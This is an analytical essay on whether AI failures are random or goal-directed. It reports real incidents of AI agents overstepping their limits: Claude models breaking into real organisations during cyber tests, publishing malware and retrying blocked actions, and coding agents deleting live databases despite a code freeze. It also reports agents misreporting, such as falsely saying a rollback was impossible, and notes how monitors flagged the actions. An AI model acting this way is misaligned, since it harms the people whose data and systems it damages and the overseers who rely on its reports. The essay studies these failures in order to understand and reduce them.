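Deceptive systems, which behave well until they have a chance to act on a hidden goal, are harder to classify. The essay complains that the paper ignores them. One of the paper's authors replied that such a system would show up as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is right in principle, but the bias would appear only if the tests included a situation in which the system would act on its goal. In ordinary tests, its few visible errors could be genuine mistakes that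 vary as much as any other system's.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but argues that policy-makers should not rely on them. Kinne's concern is "epistemic drift", in which a model's answers stay consistent with one another but gradually move away from the truth. The formula would count this as bias if someone kept the list of correct answers up to date, but many real deployments have no such list. Kinne has an interest in the question, having founded a venture around a method for detecting drift. Still, the point about missing answers is sound, and the researchers who made the measurements acknowledge that their method needs well-defined targets.

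### High variance and severe harm

Incoherent errors can still be severe. Suppose the pump delivers the correct 50 ml except in one run out of 1,000, when it delivers 1,050 ml, which might well kill the patient. The average dose is 51 ml, so bias² is 1, the variance is 999, and the total error is 1,000. By the paper's measure, the fault is 99.9% incoherent.

This holds for any rare error. If a system is right most of the time but wrong by an amount *L* with probability *p*, then

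- error = *pL*²
- bias² = *p*²*L*²
- share of error from variance = 1 − *p*.

The size of the error cancels out, so an occasional overdose of 1 ml gets the same score as an equally rare overdose of 1,000 ml. The rarer the overdose, the closer the score is to 100%. We should therefore expect a high score from a generally reliable system with a rare fault, whether or not the fault is dangerous.

Variance limits harm that has to accumulate. If 10,000 actions each push an outcome one unit in the same direction, the total is 10,000 units. If the directions are random, most of the pushes cancel and the total is typically about 100 units. This supports the sceptics on takeover, but it doesn't apply where a single action can do the damage.

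An adversarial input can make a failure look goal-directed even though the model had no goal. If an attacker finds a text that makes the model err every time, the error on that input is all bias and no variance, so it looks systematic in repeated runs. Investigators should therefore also check where the input came from.

### The 2026 test incidents

Real failures can be hard to place in either category. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a much longer analysis. In every case, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected.

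Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name, copied its user data and deleted an account. An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar after accidentally making its own task impossible.

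The failures recurred in the same direction. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in all four runs of its exercise. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the tests, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The rate is probably lower in normal use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The research model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. But when Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If the chance of stopping stayed the same for every ten actions, about 57% of replays would still be going after 100 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chance would stay the same, or whether a model that fails to stop early would never stop.

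Later steps also built on earlier ones. The record of the Mythos 5 run has almost 1,900 actions. Within the first 70 actions, the model decided to publish the software. It spent most of the session trying to do so, succeeded after about 1,400 actions, and then used the access it had gained. When one way of registering an account failed, it tried others, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number.

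In limited tests, Anthropic replayed the runs with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. Mythos 5 often tried a variation of the blocked action, while Opus 4.7 generally left the real target alone. The early version of Opus 4.6, by contrast, tried to abandon the task as soon as it found that its target was out of reach. A fault in the test software prevented this, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

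The checks therefore rule out a random slip, at least for the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. But the models were pursuing the goal in their instructions, and Anthropic found no goals beyond it, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to evade oversight. When researchers edited the research model's instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69% of replays. This fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the user forbade it. A system carrying out its own long-term plan would have had less reason to comply.

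Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays immediately after a reminder of the permitted scope, but in only 40% after three more turns of its own work. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it analysed closely.

It is less clear whether the models knew that they were doing harm. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they were using was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. When separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at the evidence from the run one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model wrote that the systems were real at only about 1% of its actions. When researchers added signs that the target was real, the model mentioned the possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead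 about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live kept it from publishing the software as planned. Anthropic attributes the behavior to biased reasoning combined with recklessness, which falls somewhere between a mistake and knowing misconduct.

The change of explanation is a good reason to classify failures by what a system does rather than what it writes about itself. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it had access only to the actions and their results.

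Anthropic was investigating its own products and relied heavily on AI models to grade the results. It also started many replays in the middle of a run that had already gone wrong, which may exaggerate how often the behaviour recurs. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

Counting failures across repeated runs is not enough to tell whether they were incoherent or goal-directed. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. If each run counts as either right or wrong, the formula above attributes 79% of the error to variance. That percentage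 would be the same whether the nine failures were random or the model persistently pursued a goal in each of them.

The same arithmetic makes a safer model look more incoherent. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%, so the share of error from variance would rise from 18% for Mythos 5 to 69% for Opus 5.

The incidents also bear on the sceptics' expectation that people will notice a system's failed attempts and stop it. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the models did not try to hide what they were doing. Yet Anthropic did not identify the January 2026 incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 until August, after a search of about 141,000 records had missed it.

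## What single wrong actions have already done

The damage from a wrong action depends more on the circumstances than on whether a goal lay behind it. Four questions help to estimate it in advance:

1. What authority does the system hold? This includes any password or key it can find, as well as those its operators meant it to have.
2. Can anyone undo the effect? A backup helps only if the same action cannot delete the backup too.
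3. How fast does the harm spread? A program can repeat an error thousands of times before a person has read the first warning.
4. Who could stop it in time? That person has to notice the problem, understand it and have a switch that works.

If harm grows at a steady rate *r* until someone stops it after time *t*, the damage is *r* × *t*, up to a limit *A*, the most damage the system's authority allows. The permanent loss is the part people cannot restore. Stopping an error sooner helps only while the damage is still growing. When one command immediately destroys everything the system can reach, the loss depends on how much it could reach and how much people can restore.

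### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it made millions of trades by mistake in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The software responsible was an ordinary order router with no AI in the modern sense. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

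According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began years earlier. Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. Its Power Peg function had a counter that stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg would still stop.

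In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Technicians installed the code in stages from 27 July, and one of them missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, because Knight didn't require a second person to review it.

Before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges after it had filled the customers' orders. From 212 customer orders it produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of roughly 1,500 a second.

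Senior staff saw a large position building up at the market open but could not quickly tell where it came from. Trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so incoming orders started Power Peg on those as well. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

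The router could trade with the firm's money, and no automatic control capped the total. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but no software enforced it. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so if it grew steadily, stopping the router after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million. Staff could have disconnected the router, but they had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

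### One failure or four million?

Whether this was a single failure depends on what one counts. One technician missed one server, but the disaster also depended on the abandoned code, the reused setting, the unread emails and the bad repair. Accident theorists would expect a combination like this.

The 4 million trades did not work together toward any goal, and that matters more to the dispute about planning. Power Peg's fault was that it took no account of what its earlier orders had achieved, whereas a system in sustained pursuit of a goal would have used that information. It is therefore reasonable to treat the trades as one incoherent failure with many effects, although a stream of wrong orders leaves people some time to intervene.

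Knight's loss also weakens the sceptics' argument that undirected errors cancel out. Errors cancel only when they push the same quantity in opposite directions. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales nearly balanced in dollars, but the firm still lost $460 million because owning too much of one company's stock does not offset owing shares in another.

### The flash crash, 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered within minutes. Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the SEC, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that the Dow Jones index dropped 573 points, or about 5.5%, in the five minutes to 2:47 p.m. It regained 543 points in the next minute and a half, and closed slightly above its level when the plunge began.

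It is harder to find one wrong action in the 2010 flash crash. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures markets regulator, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". He described a nervous day when buyers were already scarce. One institution then used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion. The institution did want to sell, so the program was not malfunctioning in the way Power Peg was, though it took account of trading volume and ignored the price. The reactions of other firms and their programs caused much of the fall in prices.

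The crash is more useful as an example of how people can stop and undo harm. An automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their prices steadied when trading resumed. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price before that period. They cancelled trades in 286 securities, but not those of an investor whose shares sold at half their earlier price.

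Unlike a deleted database, share prices could also recover partly by themselves. The companies were worth about as much at three o'clock as they had been at half past two, so buyers had a reason to come back.

### Replit, 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, had repeatedly told the agent not to make any. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

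The agent also produced fake data and wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data, according to the software blogger Vanlightly. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation had described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have treated a recoverable loss as permanent.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) traces the deletion to a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. The agent held the credentials for that database, and the freeze was only an instruction, so it did not restrict the agent's access. The agent also did not need approval for each command, according to the entry in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026).

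The false statements are weak evidence of a cover-up, and so of a goal, because agents often misreport what they have done. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs. Some of those agents may not have noticed the harm.

### PocketOS and later deletions

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, reported in April 2026 that Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and the attached backups in nine seconds, with one request to its cloud provider, Railway.

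Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's explanation. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided that deletion was a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's computer that covered everything in the account, far more than the work required. The agent sent its request straight to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the data immediately. A person who deleted the same storage through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

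The same weakness could affect other Railway customers, with or without AI. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help after losing a database through the same type of request on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

PocketOS was luckier. Its outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, but Tom's Hardware reported that Railway then restored the data, apparently in full. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

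In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one while a developer was using it and destroyed the database, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Antipov, writing for a Russian security news site, blames the agent's unrestricted rights.

The best-documented cases differ most in how much time anyone had to react:

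| Case | Authority | Speed | Who could stop it in time | What people recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Trading with the firm's money, with no enforced cap | 45 minutes | Staff, who had no procedure for disconnecting the router | The firm still lost over $460 million |
| Flash crash | Many firms' programs trading across the market | About 5 minutes | An automatic pause in futures trading | Most of the fall in prices, and some extreme trades |
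| Replit | Credentials for the live database | A few commands | Nobody, unless the agent asked first | The data |
| PocketOS | A token for the whole account | 9 seconds | Nobody, once the agent had sent the request | The data, apparently in full |

Even a deletion that takes longer than nine seconds may be too fast for the files' owner to stop in time. Claude Code, another coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in less than two minutes, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. At that rate, about 470 files a second, a user who needed ten seconds to react would have lost about 4,700 files.

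An error can also do harm slowly if nobody notices it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a case in which a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose an expensive database and duplicated other services without warning. Six months later, the developer found out from a $2,400 bill for services that should have cost about $30. Someone checking the account in the first month could have prevented most of the charges.

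Wang and colleagues describe an assistant built with OpenClaw that deleted more than 200 emails, though its user had told it only to suggest emails for deletion. The session had grown long, and the assistant lost the instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation. Another agent transferred $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet after a mix-up over the units of a token amount. A wallet's owner usually cannot reverse such a payment without the recipient's help.

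### What the wider record supports

These cases reached the public partly because they were dramatic. Three research groups have looked for incidents more systematically:

- Wang and colleagues found 72 incidents in which an agent's action had caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. No attacker was involved in 62 of them. Data loss was the most common harm, in 32 of the 72.
- Kumar and colleagues list 92 failures without an attacker among 487 records, and 87 of the 92 did real harm. Their catalogue is broader and includes some physical machines.
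- Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 safety failures in problem reports filed by users of coding tools. They rated 326 as high or critical, and 170 involved data loss.

The groups drew on overlapping material, so their totals cannot simply be added together. As Kumar and colleagues warn, the totals also don't show how often agents fail, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Al Hasan and Biswas gave the $2,400 cloud bill their top severity rating, so "critical" in their study can mean something far from catastrophic.

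Journalists can also blame an AI agent for something people did. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against more detailed sources and corrected 76. Another two conflicted with their sources, including one about the television season that Tom's Hardware had said an AI agent deleted. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error, so that loss is poor evidence about AI.

There is still good evidence that software can do serious harm, on the scale of a whole firm, without having any goal that the harm would serve. The largest loss, at Knight, did not involve AI, and owners recovered much of the data in the two best-known agent cases. None of the failures described here killed anyone, and even Knight's loss was less than half of the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk in California's law.

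### Were the permissions to blame?

Many engineers would object that bad permissions caused these incidents. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane himself blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. On this view, the company left a key with full access on a disk, its provider allowed deletions that couldn't be undone, and a script or a tired employee would eventually have caused the same loss.

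People confuse test systems with live ones too. In October 2011, after a weekend drill, a trading desk at Knight kept using test data to quote prices in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

But broad permissions do not cause a loss on their own. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose coding agents could run commands without approval and reach live databases. Two of the agents deleted tables on live systems. The team lost nothing because each table was a temporary one that a developer had just made and intended to rebuild. With the same access, the agents could have done great damage by deleting other tables.

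Wang and colleagues tested the causes of 96 reported incidents by rebuilding them as 108 offline simulations. Nearly all the simulations had a matching version without the hazard blamed in the original report. In their version of the Replit case, an agent has to fix a bug, and running the project's tests wipes the live database. In the matching version, the same tests use a temporary database. The researchers ran agents built on five current models and used a program to check for damage in the final state of the files and accounts.

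The agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of runs without it. The simulated situation explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while which of the five models was used explained 2%. These results seem to strongly support the objection.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the 2% figure comes from comparing five recent models only with one another, not with a careful engineer or even with older models. Older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 of the simulations that none of the five failed, including the one with the $441,000 transfer. If models can stop making a mistake while the hazard remains, the hazard was not the whole cause.

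In another experiment, researchers took simulations in which a model had usually caused harm and added a note after each tool result. The note named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the live database. The agents' permissions stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in only 1 of 40 runs, and the other models in at most 62%. With a neutral note of the same length, the harm rate stayed between 83% and 98%. The information an agent had when it acted therefore made a large difference to whether it caused harm.

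So the losses required both a mistake and enough authority for the mistake to do damage. The objection is right about the remedy, since a narrower token would have protected PocketOS whichever model it used. But it doesn't support the sceptics' position, because badly chosen permissions are one ordinary way operators give a system dangerous power.

Most of these mistakes were not random slips. Wang and colleagues returned to 208 harmful runs, stopped each one just before the harmful step and let the same model choose again five times. They classed only 14 of the 208 as rare slips. In another 42, the model kept causing harm, and no change they tried, including a warning just before the step, halved the rate of harm. By the measure Hägele and colleagues use, errors that recur this reliably are mostly bias.

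The simulations may overstate the danger in finished products. The researchers also ran two commercial coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, through ten of the simulated deletions and similar accidents. Both avoided harm in nine, including the Replit simulation, where they asked for permission. In the tenth, some of the user's files were only placeholders for data stored in Apple's cloud, and both products copied the placeholders and deleted the originals in all three of their runs. An operator could find such a consistent error by testing the task on a copy first. Without that test, every user who gave the agent the same task would probably lose the same files.

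## Could one error cause mass harm?

A computer error usually has to get past several people and machines before it can kill dozens of people. Nuclear forces and electricity grids are good cases for counting these barriers, because both can do mass harm and investigators have reconstructed a serious software failure in each. Neither failure involved modern AI.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

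On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched a missile. A few minutes later it reported several more, and the alert rose to "missile attack". The data came from Oko, a network of seven early-warning satellites that had formally entered service nine months earlier. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had hit a satellite's sensor at an unlucky angle, and the software had classified the glare as missile launches.

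Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellites' command centre. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the operators could also look at the satellites' pictures, which showed no launch. Petrov reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, and he expected a real one to involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the new system was not yet reliable.

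In the popular version, which Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, repeats, Petrov saved the world by not alerting his superiors. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives a less dramatic account. The alarm apparently went up the whole chain of command automatically, and Petrov's assessment followed it. Before the Soviet Union launched anything, its normal procedure required several more steps:

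1. The command post of the early-warning army, which also ran the ground radars, would assess the alarm and pass it on as real.
2. The main command centre of the Air Defence Forces would do the same.
3. The General Staff's command centre would validate the alarm and call the country's leaders.
4. The leaders would agree to issue a "preliminary command". In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command made them able to.
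5. The General Staff would wait for confirmation of the attack, normally by detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
6. The leaders would decide to retaliate and send the launch order.

The fifth step was the strongest barrier, because glare on a sensor could fool a computer, and perhaps generals, but could not set off a warhead on Soviet soil. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, and thinks the alarm would have led to the preliminary command at most. Chatham House, a British think tank, also describes that command as the possible next step.

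Others consider the night far more dangerous, including Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, who thought it was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. He argued that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had only a couple of minutes to decide. Podvig makes a stronger case about what the procedure required, but he relies largely on memoirs and interviews because almost no documents about Soviet accidents are available. The equipment also allowed a launch on warning alone, so the fifth step depended on whether the leaders were willing to wait.

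False alarms reached the General Staff on other occasions too. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. Every higher command centre received an alarm about a Chinese missile attack. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land, and nobody started the launch procedure.

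A mistake in the mid-1970s shows why the arrangement of the barriers matters as well as their number. A technical fault sent about thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognised it as an error. That is a good record if many centres have to agree before anything happens, but a poor one if a single centre can do the damage. If each centre had an independent one-in-thirty chance of obeying, there was about a 64% chance that at least one would. In this case, the order only raised the level of readiness.

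Governments can also remove a barrier by changing their policy. The United States has long kept the option of launching before enemy missiles land, and since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data that missiles are on their way. Podvig suspects that the Russian wording is partly meant to keep opponents uncertain, and that the basic procedure hasn't changed. If a state did launch on warning, however, it would no longer wait for an explosion to confirm an attack, so an error in the warning system could trigger a launch.

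### How nuclear forces use AI now

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. As the United States modernises its nuclear command, AI could change how the country processes this information, verifies it and presents it to decision-makers.

Published accounts give different impressions of how quickly AI is entering nuclear systems. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) describes AI's integration into nuclear and nuclear-related weapons as rapid. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* reports that integration has begun without the safety frameworks needed to manage it. But Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think nuclear uses are "clearly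 taking a back seat" at the US Department of Defense. The department is using AI to help protect nuclear command from cyberattacks, but it is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. These accounts may be compatible, since "nuclear-related" covers much more than the systems that warn of an attack or transmit a launch order.

In November 2024, China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step that leaves much work to do. The UN General Assembly directly addressed AI in nuclear command in its resolution of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. Every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against it, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The Arms Control Association's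 *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted no. A vote against the resolution suggests reluctance to accept outside rules, but it does not mean that a state wants AI to launch missiles.

A promise to keep a human in charge of the launch decision does not prevent AI from giving that person false information. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*,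 2026). Military planes were already in the air, according to Keating.

The story comes from four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration. After a boarding, war would still have required China to respond with force and both governments to let the fighting grow. Nuclear use would have required further decisions. But the analyst and the officers who planned the operation had already missed the error, even though the AI had no authority over weapons.

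Keating sees the incident as an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much and overlook problems the machine has not flagged. This bias matters for early warning because the Soviet officers' distrust of their equipment was a safeguard. Podvig counts the Soviet system's low reliability among the factors that reduced the danger, since operators were ready to treat a strange signal as a malfunction.

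A more accurate system could be more dangerous if people are more likely to believe its errors. Suppose a warning system produces ten serious false alarms a decade and commanders would believe one in 1,000 of them. They would be fooled an average of 0.01 times a decade. If an AI cut the false alarms to one a decade but commanders came to believe one in twenty, the average would rise to 0.05, five times as high. These figures are invented, and AI could also help commanders recognise false alarms. But showing that a lower error rate makes the system safer also requires evidence about how people react to the remaining errors.

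### When the system is a weapon

With conventional weapons, fewer barriers have to fail before an error causes mass harm, because the weapons are designed to kill and the error only has to change who dies. On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that the likely cause was outdated data in the targeting system, and that it remains unclear what role Maven, the Pentagon's AI command software, played.

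The strike has not been proven to be an AI failure, but it is the nearest recent case to mass harm from one wrong entry, and it didn't require anyone to pursue a long plan to attack a school. Human approval may have been a weak barrier because there were so many decisions to make. US forces struck 1,000 targets that day, including the school, in a barrage that Maven had made possible. If one officer had reviewed them all in 24 hours, each would have received less than a minute and a half. A team would have had longer, but a reviewer working from the same outdated record that the software used is unlikely to notice the error, however long they look.

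### The blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. A joint US-Canadian government task force traced the start of the blackout to the utility FirstEnergy in northern Ohio.

A generating unit near Cleveland shut down at 1:31 p.m., a local problem that the grid could handle. At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled because two of its processes had tried to change the same data at once. The operators saw no error message, and without alarms their screens looked normal. The manufacturer later reported that the software had run for more than three million hours at various sites without showing this fault.

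Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and switched off, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Each time, the current moved to other lines, which then heated up and sagged or switched off in turn. Several barriers should have stopped this:

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cutting trees near the lines | FirstEnergy had let them grow too tall |
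| The control-room alarm | It stalled without warning the operators |
| A backup computer | It took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later |
| Computer staff | They restarted the machines but did not check with the operators that the alarm worked |
| The regional coordinator's model of the grid | A technician had switched off its automatic updates to fix a fault and forgotten to restore them |
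| Phone calls from outside the utility | FirstEnergy's operators largely discounted them, since their own screens showed no emergency |
| Deliberately cutting off some customers | Nobody ordered this, because the operators did not understand how bad the situation was |

Shortly before 4:06 p.m., another major line switched off because its automatic protection treated high current and low voltage together as a short circuit, although the line had not touched a tree. After that the failure spread too fast for people to stop, and within about seven minutes more than 500 generating units had shut down. The task force concluded that cutting off roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line switched off could have prevented the wider blackout.

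The task force estimated that the event cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. *Lights Out* (2012), a study of death records by Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell, estimated about 90 additional deaths in New York City alone. The event therefore exceeded both the death and damage thresholds in California's AI law, although the law would not have covered the software.

The alarm fault was only one cause of the blackout. If the trees had been cut back or the regional model had been running, FirstEnergy might have lost its alarms without serious consequences. But the software helped cause mass harm by failing to alert people, even though it controlled no lines or generators. Restricting an AI to monitoring therefore does not necessarily limit the damage its errors can do.

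### AI in industrial control

Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as the valves in a chemical plant or the circuit breakers in a substation. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies warn that AI brings significant risks as well as gains in efficiency.

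Two of the risks that CISA and its partners name are model drift and the bypassing of safety processes. A model drifts when the plant changes over time and the model no longer matches it. If it learned to predict a reactor's temperature when the cooling pipes were clean, its predictions may gradually become too low as the pipes clog. Like the stalled alarm in Ohio, it could keep showing normal readings while conditions got worse. Bypassing is more direct, because an AI that can overrule the automatic shutdown removes that barrier with a single wrong override.

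Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the guidance's four principles. Operators should understand the risks of AI in these settings, consider whether a use justifies them, set up governance with continuous testing, and build in safety practices such as human oversight and incident response plans. This is sensible advice, but oversight depends on what people can see, and the blackout happened even though FirstEnergy had people in its control room all afternoon.

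In February 2026 the consultancy Gartner predicted that AI would cause a shutdown of critical infrastructure by 2028. Gartner sells advice about technology, and its forecast should count for much less than a documented incident. Such a shutdown also might not kill anyone if hospitals have working generators and engineers restore service quickly.

### Normal accidents and layers of defence

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed an influential theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He focused on two properties of systems, complexity and tight coupling. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a fault passes from one part to the next before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but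 loosely coupled, so a mistake in the admissions office rarely shuts the chemistry department. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that engineers can foresee most of the ways it might fail.

Perrow argued that systems with both properties will eventually have serious accidents, however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. Podvig thinks nuclear command appears to have both properties.

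In Perrow's view, adding safety equipment doesn't fully solve the problem, because it also adds parts that can interact. The political scientist Scott Sagan describes an example in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was actually a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. This triggered alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

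Adding AI to a plant could increase both of Perrow's properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Engineers can't easily predict what a neural network will do with unusual data, and a system that acts in milliseconds leaves people less time to correct it. But AI could also loosen the coupling by spotting trouble earlier. In Ohio, a working alarm would have given the operators well over an hour to respond. The grid became tightly coupled in Perrow's sense only at the end, when too many lines had failed for the rest to carry the load.

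The psychologist James Reason offered a more hopeful picture, usually called the Swiss cheese model. Each layer of defence is like a slice of cheese with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes are active failures, such as an operator pressing the wrong button. Others are latent conditions that may have been there for years, like the abandoned code on Knight Capital's servers.

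If *n* layers fail independently with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the chance that an error gets through all of them is

P(harm given an error) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

If a system has four layers of safeguards, and each independently misses one error in ten, only one error in 10,000 gets through and causes harm. The first two layers stop most mistakes in a well-defended system. This is the best reply to the argument that AI will cause a disaster because it makes mistakes.

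That reply assumes the layers fail independently. If a single cause disables all four at once in 1% of cases, the chance that an error gets through rises to about one in 100, a hundred times higher than if they failed independently. Ohio's barriers shared such a weakness. Once the alarm had stalled, the operators had no reason to cut demand or warn their neighbours, and they had a reason to disbelieve the people who called them. AI could create the same problem if a company used one model to run a process, check the result and summarise both for the supervisor.

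Perrow and Reason therefore both give some support to each side of the dispute about incoherent failures. A small, purposeless fault can spread through a large system, but usually only in combination with other faults. Those faults don't have to serve a purpose either. Nobody at FirstEnergy or the regional coordinator was working toward a blackout, and the faults coincided without anyone planning it.

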